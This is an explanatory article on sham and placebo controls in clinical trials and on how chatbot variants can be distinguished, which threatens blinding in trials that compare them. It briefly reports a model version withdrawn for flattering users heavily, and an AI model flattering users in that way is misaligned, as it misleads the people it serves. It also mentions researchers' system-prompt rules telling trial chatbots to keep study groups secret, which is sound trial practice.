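Today cardiologists often treat angina with percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI). They thread a thin tube through an artery and open the narrowed vessel with a small metal tube called a stent. The ORBITA-2 trial, reported by Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2023) in *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*, tested PCI against a sham procedure in 301 patients at 14 British sites. Patients first stopped their angina drugs and recorded their symptoms daily on a smartphone app for two weeks. Those who had no angina in that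 time left the trial.

The rest all went through the diagnostic part of the procedure, in which doctors imaged their arteries and measured the blood flow. The patients wore headphones that played music throughout, so they could not overhear the staff. Doctors then sedated them until they no longer responded to voice or touch, before a computer assigned each patient to an arm. Patients in the PCI arm received stents, and those in the placebo arm stayed sedated for at least another 15 minutes with no further procedure. The operator and the research staff in the room had no more contact with the patient and did not tell the recovery team the assignment. Both arms went home with the same kind of discharge letter and the same blood-thinning drugs, because a difference in drugs would have revealed who had a stent.

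After 12 weeks, the PCI arm scored 2.9 and the placebo arm 5.6 on a scale that combined angina attacks with the use of angina drugs, where lower is better. About 40% of the PCI arm and 15% of the placebo arm were free of angina. PCI also lengthened the time patients could walk on a treadmill by 59.5 seconds (95% confidence interval 16 to 103). In an unblinded trial three decades earlier, the gain was 96 seconds with an older version of the procedure that did not use stents. A placebo effect in the older trial may explain part of that gap, but the trials differed in their patients and treatments, and the newer trial's confidence interval includes 96 seconds.

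Blinding was good before patients left hospital, when Bang's index was 0.01 in the PCI arm and −0.09 in the placebo arm. At 12 weeks the patients' index had risen to 0.19 and 0.24, while the index for the staff looking after them stayed at about zero. Relief from angina alone could explain this rise. If every patient had guessed "PCI" when the angina had gone and "placebo" when it had not, the indices for the two arms would add up to about 0.49, slightly more than the 0.43 that Rajkumar and colleagues found.

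The result also depends on the care both arms shared. In the first ORBITA trial, patients spent six weeks building up their angina drugs before the procedure, and PCI then added only 16.6 seconds of treadmill time. The confidence interval (−8.9 to 42.0) included the 30 seconds the researchers had hoped to detect, so the trial did not show that PCI was useless. It tested PCI on top of intensive drug treatment, whereas ORBITA-2 tested it with little or no drug treatment.

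Sham procedures carry risks. Two patients in the placebo arm of ORBITA-2 had major bleeding around the time of the procedure. *Quality of Life Assessment in Trials of Revascularization for Chronic Stable Angina* argues that sham controls are still ethical because, without them, an ineffective procedure can spread and harm many more people who never volunteered. Many patients also decline to join these trials. Tanboga describes a trial of a treatment for irregular heartbeat in which 262 of the 1,199 people invited agreed to take part, and they may differ from those who refused.

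### Controls for talking therapies

In psychotherapy, the patient is awake and the therapist has to know what to say. The CoPPS consensus guideline, *Recommendations for the development, implementation, and reporting of control interventions* (Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Vase and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges that therapists usually know which treatment they are giving. A therapist who thinks the control is worthless may convey this through wording or manner. The guideline therefore advises researchers to involve therapists in designing the control, train them to deliver it confidently, script the conversations where possible and regularly check what therapists expect from each treatment. Patients are easier to blind, provided both treatments seem plausible and nobody tells them which one the researchers are testing.

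Deciding what the control should contain is harder. In a drug trial, the doctor's kindness is not part of the treatment being tested. In psychotherapy, a good relationship with the therapist may relieve distress directly and may also motivate patients to do the exercises. If the control therapist is just as warm, the difference between the arms excludes the benefit of warmth. Such a trial can test whether a technique, such as questioning negative thoughts, adds anything to a sympathetic conversation, but its result would mislead someone who wants to know whether seeing a therapist is better than no treatment.

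The table shows how much the choice can matter. In this invented example, people who receive the full therapy improve by 12 points.

| Control arm | Improvement in the control arm | Apparent effect of the therapy | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 4 | 8 | Technique, attention, warmth, hope, and any disappointment at having to wait |
| Attention control | 9 | 3 | Technique, and any difference in how convincing the two treatments seem |
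| Therapy without homework | 11 | 1 | Homework |

People on a waiting list go untreated until the trial ends, so comparing them with the treated group controls for the effects of time but not of expectancy. An attention control gives people similar time and contact without the content under test. *TIDieR-Placebo* (Howick, Webster et al., 2020), a guide to reporting placebo and sham controls, cites a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for fatigue in multiple sclerosis. The trial's control group learned relaxation techniques, which were meant to match the therapist's support, the homework and the patients' expectations.

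An attention control may also act as a treatment. Howick and colleagues mention a trial that offered people who research violence either group debriefings or, as the control, screenings of uplifting films. A break with a light-hearted film may well reduce stress, and if it does, the trial will underestimate the effect of the debriefings.

Researchers can also use a dismantling design, in which they remove one component of a therapy and compare the reduced version with the whole. In an additive design, they add a component to an existing treatment and compare the expanded version with the original. Both designs isolate the effect of a component well, but neither shows whether the whole therapy works. Researchers also cannot always add up the results for separate components. If homework helps only when a therapist discusses it afterwards, removing either the homework or the discussion will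 eliminate the benefit of both.

The acupuncture trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed showed that the measured effect depends on the control. The evidence on talking therapies is less direct. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials of physical, psychological, and self-management interventions for pain* pooled trials of many treatments, including conversation-based ones. CoPPS, which draws on this analysis, reports that the design of the control influenced the results. Those trials all concerned pain, so the finding applies to depression or loneliness only by analogy. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues also warn against expecting drug-sized effects when the control differs from the treatment in only one component. A small difference in such a trial may still be a good sign.

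### Sham apps

An app has no therapist who could reveal which group a participant is in, and a developer can copy its appearance exactly. Developers have had to build such copies because some apps, such as Rejoyn, are now prescription treatments. US regulators authorised Rejoyn in 2024 for adults already taking antidepressants.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152) as an Adjunct* (Rothman, Slomkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of Mirai, the main trial of CT-152. In the real app, users looked at a series of faces and decided whether each showed the same emotion as one a certain number of faces earlier. The exercise is meant to strengthen control over emotional reactions. Users also received short CBT-based lessons, each with an activity, and text messages that reinforced the lessons and encouraged them to continue. In the sham app, users did a similar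 memory exercise with shapes instead of faces. They had no lessons but also received encouraging messages. Both arms had 18 sessions over six weeks.

Rothman and colleagues describe the sham as matched for time, attention and expected benefit. But according to *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*, a sham session contained only the shapes exercise, which matched the faces exercise for time and attention. The sham had no counterpart to the real app's lessons and activities. Any advantage of the real app could therefore come from the faces exercise, the lessons or having more to do.

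Participants could also unblind the staff, for example by complaining to an interviewer about recognising emotions on faces. The measures in the protocol's summary include satisfaction with the app, but no question asking participants which treatment they thought they had received. That is a serious gap, because a person with depression might well doubt that remembering shapes is a treatment for it.

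*Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorised products, reports that depression scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 with the sham. The difference of 1.78 points narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.057), but a supporting analysis of all 386 participants found a significant difference of 2.12 points (p = 0.021). The sham arm improved about 80% as much as the treatment arm. Placebo effects may explain little of the sham arm's improvement, because participants had to have fairly severe symptoms to enter, they kept taking their antidepressants, and staff contacted them every week.

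Other developers have chosen different shams. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) reviewed trials of digital treatments for psychiatric and neurological conditions, with searches that ended in 2021. PEAR-004, an app for psychosis, taught coping strategies, while its sham showed only a timer. The sham for EndeavorRx, a video game for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), was another game that trained mental abilities less closely linked to the condition. That game probably seemed more like a real treatment than the timer did, but it may also have had effects of its own.

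Of the 313 comparative studies that Bos and colleagues found, 68 used a sham. Forty-eight of the shams had a neutral component in place of the active one, such as ordinary pictures instead of positive ones. Six lacked the active component, seven contained a different active component, and seven were weaker versions of the treatment, such as a game set to an easier level.

None of the 68 studies used a sham that researchers had validated beforehand, although a few cited earlier work in which the sham had shown no benefit. Few reported whether users found the sham as engaging as the real product. If people benefit merely from using something absorbing or from tracking their mood, a dull sham can make a useless app look effective. A sham that still contains part of the treatment can make a good app look useless. Eleven of the 43 studies with results reported only the difference between the arms,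 so readers cannot see how much the sham group improved.

Researchers can validate a sham app before the main trial. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* describes a test in which all but one user believed the sham was an active treatment, and users' depression and quality of life did not change significantly. These results met criteria set in advance, but the users had no real app to compare the sham with. A stricter test would randomise people to the real app or the sham and check whether both groups find their app equally credible.

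### Eleven types of control

A control can be anything from a waiting list to the best available treatment. *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials* (Goldberg, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes 11 types by whether the control is meant to be therapeutic, how intensive it is, whether its intensity matches the treatment's, whether masking (blinding) and expectancy match, and whether both arms receive it. It also grades how demanding each comparison is, from Class V, the weakest, to Class I.

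| Type of control | Example: control against treatment | What the comparison tests | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Waiting list against a virtual reality app | Effects beyond the passage of time | V |
| Minimal placebo | List-making app against a meditation app | Effects beyond a little attention and hope | IV |
| Intensive placebo | Attention training against training to redirect attention | Effects beyond time, attention and expectancy | III |
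| Minimal usual care | HIV education and mood texts, against the same plus personal medication reminders | Effects beyond basic care | IV |
| Active usual care | Antidepressants, against antidepressants plus a CBT app | What the app adds to a real treatment | III |
| Minimal active app | Educational app against a problem-solving therapy app | Advantage over a weaker app | III |
| Dismantling | Mindfulness app without its acceptance component against the full app | Effect of the removed component | I, for the component |
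| Additive | Digital weight-loss programme, against the same plus help with dietary lapses | Effect of the added component | I, for the component |
| Comparable app | Cognitive control app against a problem-solving therapy app | Advantage over a similar app | I |
| Other treatment outside mobile health | Weekend retreat against a mindfulness app | How the app compares with another active treatment | II |
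| Frontline treatment outside mobile health | Online CBT with a clinician's guidance against self-guided online CBT | How the app compares with an established treatment | I |

(Goldberg and colleagues call the third type "Placebo-Active", but it is not an active placebo in the sense used for drug trials.)

The classes do not rank the quality of trials. A waiting list may be sensible for a first test of a new app, because a weak control leaves a larger difference, which a small study is more likely to detect. Problems arise when reviewers pool such a study with others that used stronger controls, or when a promising app later fails against even a modest competitor. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* likewise rejects a single standard control and recommends stricter ones for riskier or more novel products.

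The classes are also a poor guide to blinding. Goldberg and colleagues treat masking and equal expectancy as a single property, and they say that the comparison of clinician-guided with self-guided CBT has it. Participants in that trial may have had equal expectations, but they were not blinded, because they could hardly have missed whether a clinician was helping them. The distinction matters for chatbots because researchers may be able to equalise expectations between two visibly different versions.

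### When researchers call a sham "personalised"

A sham that matches the treatment in time and appearance can still produce a weaker placebo effect because of how researchers describe it. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of one description on healthy young adults at a Canadian university. The participants gave a saliva sample for a supposed genetic test and wore electrodes for a supposed skin test. An experimenter then introduced a machine that was said to relieve pain but was a defunct electrical stimulator with working lights, a hidden buzzer and a barely perceptible current.

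The experimenter told half the participants that their test results would be used to personalise the machine, and adjusted its dials in front of them. The others were told that the same tests had confirmed they were eligible. Both groups received about 300 words of explanation. A research assistant who did not know which group each participant was in then applied painful heat to their forearm, with the machine sometimes on and sometimes off. In a demonstration phase, the heat was secretly lower whenever the machine was on, so that it seemed to work. In the test phase, the heat was the same whether the machine was on or off, so any relief participants reported was either a placebo effect or politeness.

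Among the 85 people in the main experiment, those with the "personalised" machine rated their pain 5.8 points lower on a 100-point scale when it was on, compared with 1.4 points lower for the others. For the unpleasantness of the pain, the reductions were 7.3 and 1.4 points. The difference was in the same direction in an earlier pilot study with 17 people.

The effect is small, and it was measured using brief pain in healthy volunteers, 71 of whom were women. The researchers excluded 12 people who had brought up the placebo effect, six from each group. Even so, the finding suggests that when trials compare a tailored treatment with a standard control, some of the apparent benefit may come from participants' belief that the treatment was tailored to them.

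Sandra and colleagues could not find out how personalisation works. The groups gave similar ratings of how well they expected the machine to work, with averages between 5.9 and 6.7 out of 10. Perhaps personalisation works through something other than expectancy, such as a better mood, or perhaps a single rating is too crude to detect the difference. Either way, researchers who find equal expectancy scores in two arms cannot conclude that the arms have equal placebo effects.

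### What the guidelines ask for

CoPPS covers physical, psychological and self-management treatments. Its central rule is that the control should copy every component of the treatment except those under study. Researchers should first set out how they think the treatment works and which components produce the effect, then design a control without those components and consider whether it might help people in some other way. The number and length of sessions, the setting, the degree of tailoring and what participants hear about the treatment should all match, unless the trial is testing one of them. Druart suggests that a control for a chatbot may also need to match the chatbot's look, feel and interactivity.

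Before the main trial, CoPPS recommends pilot testing whether people find the control credible, expect as much from it as from the treatment, and cannot tell which one they are receiving. Researchers should also consider whether participants from different arms are likely to meet and discuss their treatments. During the trial, they should measure expectations at the start and again after treatment begins, record why participants drop out, and keep outcome assessors and analysts blinded.

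Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues say every trial that relies on blinding should test it at least once, although the CONSORT guidelines do not include this. The case for testing is stronger here than in drug trials, because a matching capsule is easy to make and inspect, but researchers cannot tell whether a sham therapy is convincing without asking the people who receive it.

The guideline also discourages the word "sham" because patients consulted during its development associated it with deceit. It suggests telling participants plainly that the control is the same treatment with one component left out.

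TIDieR-Placebo is a checklist for reporting the treatment and the control side by side under the same headings, including the materials, the procedures, who delivered them, the setting, the number of sessions, any tailoring, and how closely staff and participants followed the plan. Authors who measured blinding should report their method and results, but the checklist does not require them to measure it. Howick and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which only 8% of drug trials and 27% of other trials described their placebo adequately, and they think little improved over the following decade. *Descriptions of sham acupuncture in randomised controlled trials* later applied the checklist to 609 trials and found that 15.8% reported any test of blinding and 3.8% described the setting in which patients received the sham.

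## How a chatbot's replies reveal its configuration

Two chatbots with the same screen, name and colours can still feel different to use, because most of what a user experiences is the replies. A chatbot variant is one configuration of model, instructions, memory, voice and interface, and changing any of these can affect the conversation in ways users notice. Participants may then infer something about their variant, much as people in a drug trial may guess from a dry mouth that they are taking the active drug.

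### Cues in the conversation

Tone is often the first cue to a chatbot's configuration. If a participant writes that she has failed her driving test for the third time, a warm variant might reply, "Oh no, I'm so sorry! Three times is really hard," while a neutral one might reply, "Many people need several attempts. Which part went wrong?" In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a similar contrast in an experiment in which 199 people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral one's prepared answers with emojis and emotional words, but the facts in those answers stayed the same.

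Length and formatting are just as visible. One variant may answer a question about how to sleep better in two plain sentences, while another uses five bold headings with bullet points. After OpenAI replaced the models behind ChatGPT in August 2025, VentureBeat quoted a Reddit user who had noticed at once that the usual little paragraph had become "literally one sentence".

Reply speed can also differ between arms, for instance because one variant has more stored text to process. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people the same model with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. Depending on the task, 24–29% said they had noticed a delay at 2 seconds, 60–73% at 9 seconds and 80–83% at 20 seconds. People who waited longer rated the replies as more thoughtful, and 43 of the 140 who noticed a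 delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. But in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made virtual characters seem less competent. A difference in speed between arms can therefore bias ratings in either direction, even if no participant connects it with the trial.

Refusals are easy to notice but rare. If a participant asks whether it is safe to take an extra sleeping tablet, a cautious variant may decline to answer and suggest asking a pharmacist, while another may explain what the leaflet says. Participants who never ask such questions won't see this difference. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a ChatGPT user described asking about an imaginary company dispute, being refused, and concluding that a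 more restricted model had taken over.

Memory of earlier sessions is harder to explain away. A variant with memory may open with "How did Tuesday's interview go?" and one without it with "What would you like to talk about today?" Participants can also notice forgetting, as they did in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), where the chatbot did not consistently remember their conversations. A chatbot may also use information that the participant never told it directly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomised 992 people to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their answers to an intake survey, or one with neither. The researchers had presented the survey as an eligibility check, so participants might well have been surprised when the chatbot used their answers.

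A spoken voice adds accent, pitch and pace to these cues, and regular users of a commercial product may recognise its voice immediately.

Participants take longer to notice scripted repetition. Every prepared answer from Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Someone who sees this once may take it for courtesy, but after six questions it looks like an instruction. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two stress-support chatbots over four weeks in 60 adults, without randomisation. One chatbot used data from a smart ring to compose its opening message, and the other opened every session with a fixed template that restated what the participant had just written. Participants had up to 13 sessions to notice the template. Blinding can therefore hold on the first day of a trial and fail later,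 even if the chatbot has not changed.

### Clues from outside the replies

Participants can ask the chatbot about its instructions. Researchers can forbid it to answer in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell the model how to behave. Shimgekar and colleagues told both of their chatbots never to mention study groups. A refusal to discuss instructions may still confirm that the researchers are hiding something, and a chatbot can't evade every question. If a participant asks, "What did I tell you yesterday?", a chatbot without memory must either say it doesn't know or make something up.

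Public chatbots may freely answer questions about their configuration. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive messages to a different model mid-chat. The head of ChatGPT said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his technology blog. Many users noticed the switching without asking. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes numerous Reddit threads about it, and according to The Decoder, users identified a separate safety model by name. Trial participants who compare screenshots online can quickly find out that other people's chatbots behave differently.

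Most participants can also compare the trial's chatbot with a public one. Of the 407 people in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warmth and personalisation, 183 used chatbots daily and only seven had never used one. Regular users can be sensitive to changes in a chatbot. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts protesting against the removal of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks, and they described its replacement as less creative and less nuanced.

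Users may notice that a chatbot has changed but misidentify the change. Many complained that models newer than GPT-4o had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran the same 14 emotional conversations with GPT-4o and two later models, and found average empathy scores between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10 for all three. The later models were better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give unsafe advice. This is weak evidence against the users' impression, because another language model assigned the scores and the newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5. Still, it suggests that researchers shouldn't assume a participant's description of a variant accurately reflects its settings.

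The model may change during a trial. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it after a week because it flattered users so heavily. Willison recorded that when GPT-5 reached a user's account that August, the older models disappeared without notice and existing chats opened in GPT-5. GPT-4o returned for paying users after protests. An update that reaches every arm gives participants a second variant to compare with the first, though it does not reveal who is in which arm. If the arms use different models, an update may reach only one arm.

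Researchers can often avoid this by using a dated snapshot, a version of a model that the provider promises not to alter, but the version they want isn't always available as a snapshot. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI never provided a snapshot of the later version of GPT-4o, so the most recent GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024.

### Four things a participant may know

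Participants can learn different things from these clues. Using the trial of a chatbot with memory as an example, the table distinguishes four kinds of knowledge, each of which needs a different question.

| What the participant knows | What she might say | How researchers can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Variants exist | "Other people here may have a different chatbot." | Ask whether everyone had the same chatbot |
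| This variant has a certain trait | "Mine remembers what I tell it." | Manipulation check |
| Which arm this variant belongs to | "I'm in the memory arm, and the others get one that forgets." | Guess question |
| What the researchers expect | "They hope memory will make us less lonely." | Ask what the study was about |

A participant can recognise a chatbot's trait without knowing which arm she is in. In a parallel-group trial, each person uses only one variant, so she may assume that everyone's chatbot remembers them as hers does, or that hers forgets because the software is poor. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), by contrast, each participant met several levels of warmth or empathy in turn and could compare them.

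Yazan and colleagues' experiment shows how little a perceived trait may reveal about the arm. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 on average and the neutral one's at 4.78. The difference was clear, but the neutral chatbot also scored above the midpoint of 4, so many of its users evidently found it warm. Participants weren't asked to guess their arm, but suppose that everyone who gave a rating above 4 would have guessed "warm". If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about 94% of the warm arm would have been right and about 74% of the neutral arm wrong, giving values of Bang's index of around 0.9 and −0.5 respectively. As in the acupuncture trial, most people in both arms would believe they had the real treatment, although the proportions would differ more between arms here.

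Participants who notice a chatbot's traits can sometimes work out which arm they are in, depending on what they have been told about the trial. For example, a participant who notices that her chatbot has memory can identify her arm if the consent form says that half the participants will get a version without memory, but not if it says only that the study concerns "a wellbeing chatbot". Two trials with identical chatbots can therefore differ in how well they are blinded.

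Participants can also guess the researchers' hopes before sending a message. Shimgekar and colleagues recruited with two flyers, one of which invited people to "experience a smart wearable ring" while chatting with an AI. People who read that flyer could tell that the ring was the new feature without seeing any of the chatbot's replies.

### How well machines can tell models apart

Computer programs can accurately identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier to identify the source of a reply, using 10,000 replies from each chatbot, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

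Both the wording and the formatting of replies helped to identify the model that wrote them. ChatGPT favoured words such as "certainly" and "overall", while Claude more often wrote "according to" and "based on". When Sun and colleagues replaced every word with a filler and kept only formatting such as bold type, headings and bullet points, a classifier still identified the source model with 73.1% accuracy. When they instead shuffled the words of each reply into random order, accuracy was 88.9%. Asking the models for plain text or short answers made little difference. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% with plain text and 93.0% with short answers.

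Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, needed much less text. He asked 94 models to answer questions such as "Name a smell" with one word, and repeated each question several times. Most models tend towards the same answers, but each has some unusual ones that it keeps giving. Where most say "lavender", for example, one may repeatedly say "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. To identify an unknown model, Parikh scored its answers against each stored profile:

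Score = sum over all answers of log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often the profiled model gave that answer, N is how many answers to that question its profile contains, and V is one more than the number of different answers given across all the models. The model with the highest score is the best match. Suppose that one model said "petrichor" in six of eight attempts, another said it in none of eight, and V is 20. The fraction is 6.1/10 for the first and 0.1/10 for the second, so a single "petrichor" makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the exact model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance. Adding a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points in a test with 14 of the models.

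The newest language models can do something similar without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models one story, news article or opinion piece at a time and asked which AI had written it. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of the texts generated by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It rarely identified the exact model, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

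None of this shows that participants can do the same. Sun and colleagues' classifier learned from 50,000 labelled examples, and Parikh's method needs stored profiles of the candidates. A participant sees one variant's replies, with no labels, while thinking about her own problems. Even language models are worse at recognising unfamiliar models. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, found that earlier language models identified another model's family 33.8% of the time when that model came out before their training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it came out later.

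The studies also didn't test the distinction that matters in most trials. Telling ChatGPT from Claude would reveal a participant's arm only if the arms used those two products and she knew it. Researchers more often give one model two sets of instructions, and related systems are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier reached 59.8% accuracy on four sizes of the same model, where chance is 25%, and it was barely better than chance when only the settings for random word choice differed. Instructions to be warm would probably leave much clearer traces than those settings do. A substitution in the middle of a conversation is also harder to detect. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a classifier detected a smaller Claude model substituted for a larger one 87% of the time in the smaller model's own dialogue, but only 54% of the time when it continued a dialogue that the larger model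 had begun.

The closest evidence about people comes from studies of whether they can tell AI writing from human writing, and it is mixed. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably do so with news articles. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), however, 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across texts in nine languages. Practice and attention may explain some of the difference, but neither study tested whether people can tell two chatbots apart. The results from Desai and colleagues suggest that trial participants could also get help identifying the company behind a chatbot by pasting a long reply into another chatbot and asking.

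### What it costs to hide the style

In August 2025, when many ChatGPT users were complaining that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, an anonymous developer built a website that tried to remove the clues to which model was which, so that users could compare the two blind. According to VentureBeat, visitors saw two replies to the same prompt, voted for the one they preferred and, after 5, 10 or 20 rounds, learned which model they had favoured.

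The developer told both models to write short replies without formatting, because otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which". The developer also used a version of GPT-5 that does not reason at length before answering. A slight majority of users who posted their results online preferred GPT-5. These users chose both to take the test and to share their results, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general.

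Even a large random sample would not have settled the original complaint. People missed GPT-4o's expansive, expressive replies and the rapport they had built with it over months, but the site limited both models to short plain text and showed isolated replies with no shared history. Someone could vote for GPT-5 under those conditions and still sincerely prefer GPT-4o in daily use. The blinding may also have been incomplete, because Sun and colleagues' classifier lost little accuracy when the models wrote briefly or in plain text, although human voters are likely to miss much of what a classifier can detect.

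### When the cue is the treatment

Atropine can serve as an active placebo in antidepressant trials because it causes dry mouth, a side effect that is not supposed to relieve depression. Some differences between chatbots are likewise separate from the effect being tested. If a new model replies more slowly than the old one, researchers can hold back the old model's replies until the delays match. Tan and colleagues' software buffered replies this way, then displayed the text at the same rate in every arm. Researchers can also equalise formatting, provided that it is not part of what they are testing.

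Making the two chatbots' replies indistinguishable does not work when warmth is the treatment. If the control chatbot imitates the warm replies, it is also warm, so the trial can no longer measure the effect of warmth. If researchers tone down the warm variant until nobody notices a difference, participants no longer receive the warmth that was supposed to help them. The same problem applies to humour, a soothing voice and the experience of being remembered, because any effect they have depends on the user perceiving them.

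Some treatments fall in between. A chatbot with memory could stop suggesting meditation to someone who dislikes it, without mentioning the earlier conversation. Participants might not notice, so the trial could be reasonably well blinded. But it would measure whether memory improves the advice, and not any comfort people take from being remembered.

The conflict is clearest in the manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed the difference that the researchers meant to create, as the researchers hope they did. In *Personalized to Persuade*, participants rated the warm chatbot as warmer and the personalised one as more personal, and the researchers counted the warmth manipulation as successful. In a drug trial, evidence that participants could feel the treatment would raise doubts about the blinding.

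When participants don't recognise a trait the chatbot was told to display, blinding is easier to maintain, but a null result is harder to interpret. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested eight chatbots that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and rational or emotional arguments, and was instructed not to name these traits. After three minutes with one of the chatbots, 88.6% of 193 people correctly identified its attitude, but only 59.1% identified its manner. Fewer than a quarter of those who talked to an optimistic, submissive chatbot recognised its submissiveness, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. A blinded trial would require this lack of awareness, but if submissiveness then made no difference to donations, researchers could not tell whether the trait was ineffective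 or the chatbots had failed to convey it.

A successful manipulation check is evidence that participants perceived the trait, but not that they knew their arm or what the researchers hoped to find. If warm replies make people more hopeful, and would do the same for anyone using the chatbot at home, that hope is arguably part of the effect of warmth. If participants are hopeful because they have worked out that the researchers are testing warmth and that they got the promising version, the benefit comes from being in the trial and may disappear outside it. The check cannot distinguish these cases, because participants would give the same warmth rating in both.

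The check can also give participants ideas they would not otherwise have had. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) asked people how far they agreed that "the chatbot's language style seemed to adapt" to their own way of talking. Anyone who reads that statement learns that the researchers are interested in adaptation, and may look back on the conversation differently. Yazan and colleagues asked their warmth questions after the main task, so these questions could not influence answers to the factual ones. *The Bots of Persuasion* ran its check on a separate group of people, who were never asked to donate.

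## What participants noticed in trials of chatbot variants

Researchers who compare chatbot variants often check whether participants perceived the trait being tested, but they seldom ask which arm participants think they are in. There is therefore little direct evidence of how well blinding works in these trials. The best evidence comes from a small trial of the mental health app Woebot, in which researchers asked participants to guess their arm. In two larger sets of experiments, one on warmth and one on flattery, participants answered other questions that show what people perceive in a chatbot's replies and how they explain it.

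### Generative or rules-based?

Woebot leads its users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy in short conversations. Writers at Woebot Health, the company behind it, wrote its lines in advance, and rule-based software chose among them. In October 2023 the company began testing a version in which language models wrote some of the replies, as Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. The trial included 160 US adults who had never used the app. They were randomly assigned to the generative version (81 people) or the rules-based one (79 people) for two weeks. Neither the participants nor the trial's statistician knew who had which version.

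Both versions of Woebot asked users how they felt and why, then helped them question a negative thought or list things they were grateful for. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood them for 98% of the problems they described, compared with 69% for the rules-based version. For example, one user wrote that the day had been stressful and that they felt depressed. The generative version replied that the stress seemed to have left them feeling down, and the user answered "Pretty much" when it asked if that was right.

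About three in ten of the rules-based version's replies missed the point, but most of its users did not identify it as the simpler version. In the generative arm, 66% of participants identified their version correctly, compared with 34% in the rules-based arm. If everyone chose one of the two versions, 66% of each arm would have guessed that theirs was generative, so a participant's guess would have carried no information about which version they had. Bang's index, the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, would be 0.32 in the generative arm and −0.32 in the rules-based arm, which sum to zero.

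Woebot Health's own account of its chatbot trial reports that most people in both arms thought they had the generative version. Similarly, most people in both arms of the acupuncture trial by Lee and colleagues believed they had the real treatment. Hopes for the new technology should therefore have been about equal in the two arms of the Woebot trial. Outcomes were also similar. Satisfaction averaged 23.5 with the generative version and 24.0 with the rules-based one, on a scale from 8 to 32, and users' sense of a bond with Woebot averaged 3.9 out of 5 in both arms. The trial was too small to rule out modest differences.

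The guesses are hard to interpret because Campellone and colleagues do not report how many people answered the question or how many said they didn't know. The table holds the reported 66% and 34% fixed and varies the share of unsure participants, assuming this share was the same in both arms.

| Unsure in each arm | Generative arm: said "generative" / "rules-based" | Bang index | Rules-based arm: said "generative" / "rules-based" | Bang index | Sum |
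|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66% / 34% | 0.32 | 66% / 34% | −0.32 | 0 |
| 10% | 66% / 24% | 0.42 | 56% / 34% | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| 15% | 66% / 19% | 0.47 | 51% / 34% | −0.17 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, people in the generative arm were somewhat more likely to guess "generative" than people in the rules-based arm, so the guesses carried some information about which chatbot people had used. Most people in the rules-based arm also guessed "generative", so the share who were unsure in that arm cannot have been much higher than 15%.

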